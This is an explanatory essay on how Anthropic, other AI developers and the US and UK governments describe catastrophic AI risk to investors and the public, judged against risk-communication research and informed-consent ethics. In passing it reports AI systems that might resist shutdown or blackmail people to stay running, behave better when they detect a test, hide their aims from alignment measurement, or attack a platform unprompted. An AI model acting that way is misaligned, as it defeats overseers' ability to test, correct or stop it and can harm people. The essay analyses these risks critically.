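# Communicating catastrophic AI risk to the public: reassurance, alarm and informed consent

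## What risk communication and informed consent are

Developers of advanced AI and some governments tell the public that the technology could cause a catastrophe, that the danger is under control, or both. What they say matters because the danger, if real, would affect almost everyone, and very few people can check it. Two older bodies of thought are relevant to what they should say. One is research on risk communication, much of it about public health and regulation. The other is the doctrine of informed consent, which comes from medical ethics.

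For example, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has used a different tone with investors than with customers. In October 2026 it filed a prospectus, the document that a company must publish before it sells shares to the public, and raised the concern that advanced AI systems, without enough safeguards and oversight, "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude website had the slogan "Think fast, build faster" and offered a $20 monthly plan "for everyday productivity", with a link to the company's safety policy at the foot of the page. In early November, days after the filing, Anthropic was comparing its plans there by features and usage limits.

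Neither text appears improper. Companies that go public commonly list a wide range of risks, as Jay Ritter, who studies such offerings at the University of Florida, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Price lists are not expected to discuss extinction. Still, investors and customers received very different accounts of the same technology, and the two groups overlap, since Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares for retail investors, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026).

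### Catastrophic and existential risk

A catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or the breakdown of society. An existential risk is the chance of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The main difference is whether humanity could recover. A pandemic that killed one person in ten would be a catastrophe, but the survivors could rebuild. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever remove would count as existential even if it killed few people. Speakers often combine the two risks, as Anthropic did with its “or”, so a listener who hears a figure of, say, five per cent cannot tell whether it refers to a disaster humanity could recover from or to human extinction.

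Risk communication and informed consent both involve describing a chance of harm, which makes it hard to check afterwards whether the speaker was honest. A disaster may not happen even when the warning was well founded, and a baseless reassurance may turn out to be right by luck. Judging either one requires looking at the evidence the speaker had at the time.

The fears centre on frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the most capable level of their time, and involve two main risks. One is misuse, in which people use a model to cause harm. The prospectus gives cyberattacks and the design of biological weapons as examples, in a passage quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The other is loss of human control, in which AI systems act against what people intend and people can no longer correct them or switch them off. Stuart Russell,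 a computer scientist at Berkeley, was describing this second risk when he spoke of AI systems “taking control and human civilisation being collateral damage”, in an interview reported in Market Realist's *Top researcher warns Big Tech’s AI race is like playing ‘Russian roulette’* (2026). A safeguard that blocks requests for weapon designs does little about a model that resists shutdown, so a general statement that “the safeguards work” means little unless the speaker says which risk they address.

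### Two views of risk communication

Risk communication is the exchange of information and judgement about a danger between those who study or create it and those exposed to it. When a committee of the US National Research Council wrote *Improving Risk Communication* (1989), most people used the term for one-way messages from experts to everyone else. The committee found this too narrow and defined risk communication as "an interactive process of exchange of information and opinion", in which a risk message is only one item. The process also includes what people send back, such as their objections to the laws and institutions behind the message. On this definition, risk communication includes both a petition to halt AI development and a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its capabilities, tests and safeguards.

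The narrower usage was based on the technocratic view, in which risk is a scientific question about probability, experts answer it, and communication delivers the answer. *The Evolving Field of Risk Communication*, a research review, reports that many researchers and practitioners in the early 1980s considered expert assessments objective and lay opinions irrational, and saw their task as bringing lay opinions into line with expert assessments. Critics later called this the deficit model because it attributes the problem to something the public lacks. Before the technocratic view, government, science and industry usually said nothing about risks. According to *Risk communication and human biomonitoring*, they long believed that a risk needed no communication as long as they could control it and keep it at an acceptable level, but they gave up this belief as public resistance to their projects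 grew.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described the change as a series of stages. Practitioners begin by getting the numbers right, then tell people the numbers, and when that fails, explain what they mean. Next they compare the risk with other risks, and then they describe the benefits as well. In the last two stages they try to earn trust and finally bring the public in as partners. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication* treats the list as a recipe in which each stage builds on the one before and good communication needs all seven. *Risk Perception and Communication, Plugged‐In* objects that Fischhoff was writing a somewhat tongue-in-cheek history, which readers turned into a manual. Its writers also think that many practitioners still work mainly on getting the numbers right, telling people what they are and, to a limited extent, explaining them. This is an informed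 impression, based on the writers' own observation and a similar remark by another researcher rather than on a count.

The socially situated view starts from the hearer's circumstances and holds that people judge a risk by its probability and also by who imposes it, who benefits and whether they had a say. A climber may, without miscalculating, accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of death on a mountain and refuse the same chance from a factory upstream. She chose the mountain and enjoys the climb, but nobody asked her about the factory. *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that most people accept a ban on hard drugs but would regard a ban on alcohol as overreach. They distinguish the two because of their views about how much risk individuals may take on for themselves, and mortality rates would not settle that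 question.

The same review describes a scheme by the sociologist Ortwin Renn that shows where each view applies. Renn distinguishes debates about technical facts, about experience and trustworthiness, and about values. For example, whether an AI model could help someone make a pathogen is a technical question, and much of what people need there is information. Whether the developer would admit that it could is a question of trust, which calls for dialogue and a record of meeting expectations. Whether anyone should build such a model at all is a question of values, which a better risk estimate doesn't answer. For debates about values, Renn calls for mediation, with fair representation of everyone the decision affects.

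The technocratic view still has some merit. People overestimate how often memorable events happen and filter out news that contradicts what they already believe, and discussing a wrong estimate does not make it correct. But the view requires a correct estimate to pass on, and experts have not agreed on one for an AI catastrophe. It also assumes an expert who stands apart from the hazard. *Best practices* reproduces a list of roles in disputes over climate change, including those who generate the risk, those who research it, those who inform others about it and those who bear it. A frontier AI developer generates the risk, does much of the research on it and informs the public about it. On the socially situated view, that combination of roles is part of what people reasonably judge.

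### Reassurance, alarm and candour

A risk message may be meant to increase understanding, change behaviour, build trust in an institution or let people take part in a decision. These purposes can conflict. An official who wants the public to trust a regulator has a motive to leave out the regulator's failures, even though the public would need to know about them to understand the risk.

Reassurance is a message meant to lower concern, and alarm is a message meant to raise it. The evidence may or may not warrant either. Over-reassurance is reassurance that is stronger than the evidence allows. Candour is separate from both and means saying what one knows, does not know and believes, even when it is unwelcome.

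Both reassuring and alarming messages can be honest or dishonest. Suppose a developer tests whether a new model helps novices make a biological weapon, outside scientists repeat the test, and both find the model no more useful than an ordinary web search. The developer is offering honest reassurance if it announces that the model adds little to this particular danger and names the tests it has not run. A second developer is raising alarm dishonestly if it finds nothing unusual in its tests but, to impress investors, hints to journalists that its next model may be too dangerous to release.

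Most real cases are probably less clear than these. A developer might state, truthfully, that its safeguards stopped every attack in a trial, but omit that the attackers had only two days. The statement would be accurate but lack candour. A minister might then repeat it in good faith, not knowing how short the trial was. The minister would be candid but would still over-reassure the public.

Outsiders also struggle to tell what a communicator intends. Newspapers focused on the frightening passages in the Anthropic prospectus, but the commentator thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated the problem of keeping AI in line with human intentions as a fairly ordinary one, and was “downplaying the danger quite a lot”. The same sentence about extinction may alarm a reader who has never considered the idea and seem evasive to one who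 thinks about little else. The lawyers may have intended neither effect, since a list of risks also protects a company from investors who later lose money.

### The four parts of informed consent

Informed consent is permission that a person gives freely after hearing and understanding the relevant facts. In medicine, it replaced an older habit of reassurance over the twentieth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* quotes an ancient Hippocratic text that told physicians to “conceal most things from the patient” and to give their orders cheerfully. Now a patient who is capable of deciding may refuse a treatment that every doctor recommends. A person always consents to a particular act by another party, under a certain description.

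Whoever proposes the act has a duty to disclose information about it. In a clinical trial, this covers the purpose, methods, risks and benefits, and the alternatives to taking part. Depending on the legal standard, a doctor must tell the patient what professionals customarily mention, what a reasonable person would find relevant, or what that particular patient would find relevant. A doctor who lies breaches the duty, as does one who explains in Latin knowing that the patient cannot follow it. On the usual view, the doctor does not breach it if the patient is uninformed only because the science is at an early stage.

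Comprehension is a further condition, because people can be told a fact without understanding it. Trial participants tend to overestimate the benefit to themselves and underestimate the risks, partly because they don't realize that the purpose of a trial is to produce knowledge. More disclosure can reduce understanding, since a form that lists every serious risk may be too long to absorb. Philosophers disagree about whether consent is invalid when the person fails to understand. Some think a fair opportunity to understand is enough.

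Voluntariness means the person is free to refuse. If a family forces a woman to donate a kidney, her signature is a poor reason to operate, even if she understands the surgery well. Research participants also have the right to withdraw at any point, even after agreeing to take part.

Authorisation is the act of giving permission in a way that others can recognise. A patient can do this by signing a form or, by convention, by not protesting when a nurse approaches with a syringe. Where no such convention exists, silence is much weaker evidence of permission, and some writers dismiss "presumed consent" as a fiction. Authorisation is easy to overlook when the subject is communication, because a person can hear and fully understand a warning without giving permission for anything.

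Anthropic's investors bought a record $81.3 billion of shares, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), with warnings available to them. In doing so they authorised a risk to their own money, which looks much like informed consent, at least for those who read the document containing the warnings. The same document mentions a risk to humanity, which also falls on people who bought no shares and whom nobody asked. Whether a doctrine made for individual patients can extend to them is contested.

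### From source to consent

Before the public could consent to such a risk, someone would have to explain it to them, usually a developer or a government. The interests and record of that source affect whether people believe it. The risk is also difficult to put into words when its probability is in dispute. People's existing beliefs and fears affect how they respond, and the message may leave them calmer, more frightened or indifferent. Only then does it make sense to ask whether they have agreed to run the risk, individually or through a collective decision. Early failures affect the later steps, since people who distrust the source may never consider what it says, and people who misunderstand the message cannot consent to the risk it describes.

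## What AI developers tell the public about catastrophic risk

AI developers tell the public about catastrophic risk in several kinds of text, which have different readers and carry different penalties for false statements. Anthropic is the easiest developer to study because in 2026 it published technical reports on its models, essays by its chief executive, advertising and a prospectus.

### System cards and risk reports

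A system card, published with a new model, is long and technical, so its readers are probably researchers, journalists, regulators and the security staff of business customers more than ordinary users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, opens by comparing the model with Claude Fable 5, which the company had assessed as posing "very low alignment risk". (Alignment is the match between what a model does and what its developers intend.) Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5, and Anthropic saw no new alignment properties of concern in Opus 5. The reassurance about Opus 5 therefore depends partly on the assessment of Fable 5 being right. In the card for a later model, Opus 5.5, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "low".

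Ratings like these cover less than many readers would guess. In a report on an earlier model, Opus 4.6, Anthropic rated the risk that the model's own actions would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe as "very low but not negligible." The rating excluded cases in which people deliberately use the model to do harm, such as AI-assisted bioterrorism.

A card may also describe one model with two sets of safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but that Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A statement about how easily criminals could misuse "the model" might therefore be true of Mythos but false of Fable.

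Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which need not accompany a release. Its *Risk Report* (2026) for February sets out the company's case on sabotage as a chain of claims, from what experience with earlier models and training incentives would suggest to what the company found in its tests before release. The August report disclosed a model that Anthropic was keeping for internal use, which no product launch would have revealed. Anthropic described it as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, with a lead of only about a month of progress on one capability index. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, guesses that the index understates the gap and that the model is several releases ahead.

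### Executives' essays and interviews

Nobody prescribes the contents of essays and interviews, so they show what a company's leaders choose to tell politicians, journalists and the wider public about danger. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a 38-page essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", in January 2026. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he criticised the "doomerism" of 2023 and 2024 as exaggerated but added that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023".

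In June the Anthropic Institute, which is part of Anthropic, published "When AI Builds Itself", on the use of AI to develop more AI. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, by itbb, summarises it as saying that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, and that a typical engineer was shipping about eight times as much per day as in 2024. The Institute recommended that the world keep "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Three days before publication, Anthropic had confidentially submitted its draft prospectus. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) mentions the long-standing charge that such warnings are "doom marketing".

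In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being told to. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

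He proposed that independent evaluators work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's, and immediately committed Anthropic to this. He also proposed that companies in democracies coordinate on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, and that democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He stressed that pacing does not mean halting. He said he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to show the failures that researchers needed to study, so extra time would have helped little. He thinks a year or two of studying current models would be worthwhile.

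*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposed legislation but described the size of the danger more calmly than the first part. Amodei argued that the risks depend on how people build and govern AI, and that with the right choices "we can make them very small". He rejected the picture of AI development as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but promised that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible.

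AI developers who estimate the risk in interviews often define it loosely. At a conference in September 2025, Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he meant outcomes ranging from the destabilisation of society and severe misuse to existential threats. A year later, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported Amodei's figure as a 10% to 25% probability that AI destroys humanity, a much narrower event.

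Employees can be blunter than their companies. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He was supporting a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned with a similar warning. The State of AI reports that Hubinger put the chance of this happening within the decade above 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

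### Product pages and advertising

Far more people probably see the product pages than any of these documents. The Claude pages described in the previous section promote speed and everyday usefulness, and mention safety policy only in a link at the bottom. US consumer law forbids deceptive advertising, which can include omissions that mislead people about something that affects their choice of product. But one customer's $20-a-month subscription has almost no effect on whether AI causes a catastrophe, so it would be hard to argue that the customer needs a warning about extinction to choose a plan.

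The Associated Press, in a story carried by Mint, notes that Anthropic courts business customers by emphasising how seriously it takes safety. A bank that buys Claude mostly wants to know that the model won't leak its data or delete its files. Assurance on those points is weak evidence about whether people could keep control of much more capable systems.

### The prospectus

Anthropic's prospectus, made public on 26 October 2026, is written for investors, but analysts, lawyers and reporters read it too. Its 93 pages of risk factors attracted much comment, and the Associated Press compared them with SpaceX's 38. Page counts are a poor measure of a company's concern about catastrophe. Much of Anthropic's list covers other risks, such as its dependence on chips made in Taiwan, its dispute with the Pentagon and local opposition to data centres.

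In its SEC filing, Anthropic writes that its most capable models have shown abilities that could meaningfully help people seeking chemical or biological weapons. It concedes that its safeguards "are incomplete", may be out of date and have not always held, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). It also says that it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and cannot guarantee that it will identify the capabilities it ought to restrict, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. It warns that models might "resist shutdown" or blackmail people to stay in operation, as CBS News reports, and that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them.

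Anthropic also acknowledges that a model may behave better when it recognises a test. In the draft that Reuters saw before publication, the company called this "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, which relays the Reuters report, notes that the draft described safety work as resource-intensive but gave no figure for its cost. Anthropic had said elsewhere that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety.

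The company uses more distant wording for extinction risks. It writes that "concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" that advanced AI could pose such risks without appropriate safeguards. As thezvi observes, existential risk appears only briefly and in the passive voice. About seven weeks earlier, Hubinger had used the first person, writing "we really do earnestly believe".

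Investors also heard a more hopeful message. In Anthropic's investor video, Amodei spoke of "an age of miracles" if the company gets this right, and of the need to manage the risks carefully, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). Three weeks of headlines about extinction did not visibly deter buyers. The final price of $83 a share was above the planned range of $70 to $78 and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026).

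### Contradictions and different questions

The system card's "very low" and the prospectus's "catastrophic or existential" are mostly compatible, though they look like opposite messages for different audiences. The card covers one model at the time of release, while the prospectus also covers what the technology might become. A doctor can consistently tell a heavy smoker that his lungs are clear today and that he may well die of lung cancer. But the card's assessment goes out of date quickly. If Amodei is right about the next six to twelve months, the public can infer little about the risk in the summer of 2027 from a rating of "low" in September 2026.

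The two documents do overlap on how far the tests can be trusted. If models behave differently when they suspect a test, the evidence for today's "very low" rating is weaker. In its prospectus, quoted by Nolan, Anthropic warns that its ability to measure alignment "may decline" as models get better at concealing their aims. Anthropic has also discussed models' awareness of testing in system cards, so it has not hidden the problem, but a reader who remembers only the rating will miss the caveat.

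Amodei's 25% and his "very small" are also compatible, because the second applies only if people make the right choices. Suppose "very small" means 1%. Even if the wrong choices made disaster certain, an overall chance of 25% would imply about a 24% chance that the world chooses wrongly. If the wrong choices led to disaster only half the time, that chance would be about 49%. He may have become more optimistic in the fourteen months between the two statements. If he hasn't, the later one leaves out how likely he thinks people are to make the right choices, which a worried reader would most want to know.

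The gap between Hubinger's "we believe" and the prospectus's "concerns have been raised" is harder to explain by a difference in subject, because both are about extinction from future AI. The prospectus's sentence is accurate, since people inside the company do have such concerns, but an investor could not tell from it that the head of alignment science puts the chance above one in ten. The cautious wording is partly defensible, because a prospectus speaks for a whole company, whose staff presumably disagree about the odds, and one employee's estimate is not a corporate finding. It is still less candid than what the company's staff say in public.

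The essays and the prospectus are hardest to reconcile on recursive self-improvement. Amodei told the public in September that developers must pursue it "very carefully, if at all", and in November he proposed legal speed limits to prevent the full version. As thezvi reads the prospectus, the same process is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals without it. A company can consistently want a rule that binds everyone and keep racing until one exists. But someone who read only the essays would expect more restraint from Anthropic than someone who read only the prospectus.

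Its statements about a pause are also not fully consistent. In June the Institute wanted the world to keep the option of pausing, provided that developers elsewhere agreed and someone could enforce it. In November Amodei called a pause infeasible. The Institute could want the option without wanting to use it, but the world can't keep that option if a pause is infeasible.

### OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI

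OpenAI has not published a prospectus. It submitted a draft confidentially in 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026). Its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that it would probably be ready to list in 2027, according to UA.News' *OpenAI may be ready for IPO in 2027, Brockman says*. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, has publicly acknowledged the risk of extinction. In May 2023 he, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

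OpenAI's technical reports rate a model's capability in fields like biology and cybersecurity, using levels such as High and Critical from its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI then decides whether its safeguards are sufficient. Anthropic's "very low" describes the risk that remains after safeguards. A newspaper reader can't be expected to know that the same model could be "High" at one company and "very low" at the other without the companies disagreeing.

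Google's parent, Alphabet, has been a listed company since 2004, and its annual reports describe the risks of AI largely as legal liability, competition and brand damage. Google has a framework of capability thresholds much like OpenAI's. It has sometimes been slow to report on particular models, and in 2025 it did not publish the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro until weeks after releasing the model.

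Meta has said less about catastrophe. Mark Zuckerberg's July 2025 open letter on "personal superintelligence" was mostly about benefits and briefly acknowledged new safety concerns. The framework Meta published earlier that year covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but not loss of control.

Elon Musk has repeatedly put the chance that AI annihilates humanity at 10% to 20%. By contrast, when his company SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026, the risks listed in its filings included reputational harm from the "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes of the chatbot Grok.

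### What the law requires

AI developers owe their strictest duty of disclosure to investors. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, a company that sells shares to the public must disclose the material factors that make the investment risky. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Buyers can sue if the filing contains a material falsehood or omits something needed to keep it from being misleading. They need not prove that the company meant to deceive them, and they usually need not prove that they read the filing. The company can be liable even if it acted in good faith, but directors and underwriters can escape liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care. Damages depend on the fall in the share price and cannot exceed the offering price. Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83, so it could in theory owe up to about $81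 billion.

The law also restricts what a company may say outside the prospectus. Anthropic (2026) announced its draft filing in June in a few sentences, under a rule that lets a company say little more than that it plans an offering. The State of AI argued before the prospectus came out that existential risk had been unusually easy for Anthropic to discuss, because doing so set the company apart from its rivals, and that a signed filing would change this. Legal liability may help explain the cautious wording, since lawyers have reason to avoid any claim about extinction that they could not defend in court.

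California comes closest to requiring AI developers to tell the public the truth about catastrophic risk. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage it. The Act's threshold for "catastrophic" is much lower than in ordinary usage. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks carried out without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control.

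The ban covers exaggeration as well as false comfort, and its wording is broad enough to include essays and advertisements. But it has large gaps. It doesn't cover omissions, such as a product page that never mentions catastrophe, and it may not cover forecasts about AI in general, as opposed to the developer's own models. The Act also exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the ban, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic takes in $1 million about every sixteen minutes, based on the $16.3 billion in revenue that Hindustan Times reports for the first half of 2026.

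SB 53, too, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. They may remove trade secrets and anything whose release would endanger security. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. It requires developers to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation, including a false statement, and up to $3 million for later ones.

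The European Union's rules direct most of the information to officials. Under the AI Act, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents to regulators. The Act entitles the public to a summary of the training data, which is of little use for judging catastrophic risk. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice also agree to send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each model, but they need to publish a summary only where this helps to assess or reduce the risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The European Commission can fine a provider that breaks the Act, including by giving the Commission misleading information, up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

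Suppose Anthropic had stated in its prospectus that a safeguard worked when it had failed in testing, and the safeguard's failure then led to a disaster and a collapse in the share price. A shareholder who bought in the offering could sue over the false statement and recover money. Someone injured in the disaster who owned no shares could sue for the injury, and would normally have to prove fault and causation, but could not sue under securities law for having been misinformed. Even a successful claim might not be paid in full. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. SB 53 also treats investors' losses separately from other harm, and does not count a fall in the value of shares as property damage.

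The investor's protection covers only money. As thezvi points out, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. Securities law gives bystanders something too, because anyone can read the prospectus for free, and it contains admissions about failed safeguards and unreliable tests that are not on the Claude pricing page.

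## What governments tell the public about catastrophic AI risk

Elections, legislatures and the press are the main checks on what officials tell the public about AI, because citizens can rarely sue a government over a misleading speech the way investors can sue a company over a misleading prospectus. Officials also have to consider how allies, rivals and markets will react, which gives them extra reasons to soften a warning and occasionally to strengthen one.

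### How an official message is made

An official statement about a technical danger usually starts with advice from scientists, engineers or intelligence staff. Political leaders then consider how the statement would affect trade, investment and relations with other states. Officials settle the wording, and the public normally sees only the final version.

On 2 December 2026, US agencies described the same danger in two ways. AI companies had told the government about discoveries that affected the security of some encryption in use. The National Security Agency (NSA) and two other agencies said jointly that these discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA separately urged those who run the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to stronger encryption. The NSA called the discoveries,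 together with advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat" in its own news release, quoted in CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

The two messages are compatible. Replacing encryption is slow, and adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, so a network operator may need to hurry even if nobody can break the encryption today. But the phrase "immediate and widespread" rules out only a threat that is both, which leaves open a threat to a few systems now or to most systems in two years. The agencies did not name the affected systems, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). They had a good reason, since naming a weak system helps attackers, but without the names readers could not tell how reassured to be. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings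 spark confusion*, reports that outside experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to upgrade quickly.

Governments may leave an agreement about AI risk out of their official statements. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a television interview that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed in November 2026 that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. The declaration that the two men signed with Vladimir Putin that month, printed in Global Times' *Full text* (2026), repeats that nobody can win a nuclear war and does not mention AI. In 2024, Joe Biden and Xi did include a narrower understanding, on human control of nuclear weapons, in their official accounts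 of a meeting. Rivals may find it easier to agree on something they don't have to publish, but citizens then have no official text to hold them to.

### The United States

Trump made his most sweeping statements on 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for slower development. In posts quoted in NDTV's *SICK Conspiracy*, he called the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" a hoax. He said the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president. He also compared the warnings to those about climate change, which he calls a scam, according to Gulf News' *‘I am the hoax buster’*.

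Trump's own administration had been more guarded. The United States federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) said that the most powerful AI systems might soon pose new risks to national security, through cyberattacks and the development of biological and other weapons. If Trump meant "all other things bad" literally, he was calling those risks a hoax too.

Two weeks later Trump brought technology executives to the White House. On 29 September he vowed not to "stifle" AI, and he and the leaders of six companies (Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves.*" The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats,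 and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. They also agreed to work with an independent outside auditor and to have a board committee oversee all of this.

Trump called the one-page Accord "morally binding". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that it is not legally enforceable and that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. The signatories left room for later laws. Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

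The Accord aims partly to give customers and the public more confidence in advanced AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta immediately wrote that it "should give people more confidence". At that point, much of what could justify this confidence had been promised but not yet done. The companies had until 31 December to hire an outside auditor and until 31 January 2027 to set minimum standards for their controls, according to White House dates reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories chose no common auditor or testing method. The auditors report to the company's board, and none of the four commitments requires a company to publish its auditor's findings.

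The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that Trump had also ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The White House said that today's systems do far more than the old name suggests, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). But researchers already use "superintelligence" for the future systems that many of them fear. Trump presumably meant AI in general when he called super intelligence "almost completely good" in November, whereas Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, was referring to something that does not yet exist when he warned that month that superintelligence was arriving. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* had to explain which meaning Wang intended.

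On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to report to the president on AI's risks, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from excessive regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. At its first meeting the Force asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). The request came a month after the president had told the public that the danger was a hoax. Trump also said that the Force would consult consumers and religious groups, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

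Clayton has sounded more like a regulator than Trump has. "The American people want to know the government is the cop on the beat," he said in an interview covered in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He said that the new task force was considering whether to make developers report incidents, and that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website. Other officials describe the danger mainly as misuse by hostile people. In November the Justice Department set up its own task force to keep the technology from being "manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad" (Engadget, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026), a description that leaves out loss of control.

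By late November Trump was telling an audience in China that AI had "some bad elements" and that "we have to be careful". Some members of Congress went much further. Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, and Senator Bernie Sanders cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%. That autumn, American elected officials variously described the same danger as a hoax, a manageable problem and an emergency.

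### The United Kingdom

British officials warned early about catastrophic AI risk. In October 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said in a speech that, in the most unlikely but extreme cases, humanity could lose control of AI completely. He said he had to be honest with people about such risks, and immediately added that this was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now".

A week later, the European Union and 28 countries, including rivals such as the United States and China, adopted the Bletchley Declaration at a summit Sunak hosted. They agreed that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", which covers both misuse and loss of control. They did not say how likely such harm was or what would count as catastrophic, and they probably could not have agreed on either.

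Sunak's government also set up the AI Safety Institute to test frontier models. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the next government, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. He presented the change as part of a plan for economic growth. The new name suits misuse better than loss of control, but the institute has continued to study both.

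The institute's results are among the most informative things any government has published on the subject. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that leading models completed about half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. Testers found ways around the safeguards of every system they examined, which took about ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. On tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers, success rose from 5% to 60% in two years, but the institute doubted that models could yet do this in real conditions. The report is candid about good news, bad news and the limits of the tests. However, the institute does not certify any model as safe, so readers without technical training have to work out what the figures imply.

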